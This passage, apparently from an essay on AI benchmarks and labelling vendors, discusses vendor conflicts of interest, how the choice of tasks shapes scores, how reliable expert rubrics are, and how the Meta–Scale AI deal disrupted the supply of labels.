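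Vendors that publish tests also have conflicts of interest. If a vendor sells training data in the same field, a test that leading models fail helps advertise that data. A developer that buys the data may also do better on the vendor's test, even if no questions leak, because the same experts wrote both sets of tasks in a similar style. This doesn't show that any vendor has favoured a customer, but scores would be easier to interpret if vendors disclosed which ranked developers had bought similar data from them.

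Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The top score on Mercor's test of office work is 75.5%, while *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of 12% on its own test. Kan and colleagues left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI revenue to be concentrated elsewhere. Neither score measures what share of a lawyer's or analyst's work a model can do.

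High pay can improve quality by attracting better-qualified people, but it also tempts some to have a chatbot write their criteria, and it makes assigning the same task to more than one expert expensive. When one expert writes a rubric and others only review it, nobody learns whether a second expert would have chosen the same criteria. Having two experts independently write rubrics for even 5% of the tasks would let the buyer estimate how closely their criteria match.

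A change in a labelling company's ownership can disrupt the supply of labels. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and several of Meta's rivals reportedly cut back their work with the company. They had reason to worry, because a developer's prompts and rubrics reveal what it is trying to improve. But a developer that switches vendors gets different experts and reviewers, so it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from its model or from the new graders unless both vendors grade some of the same answers.
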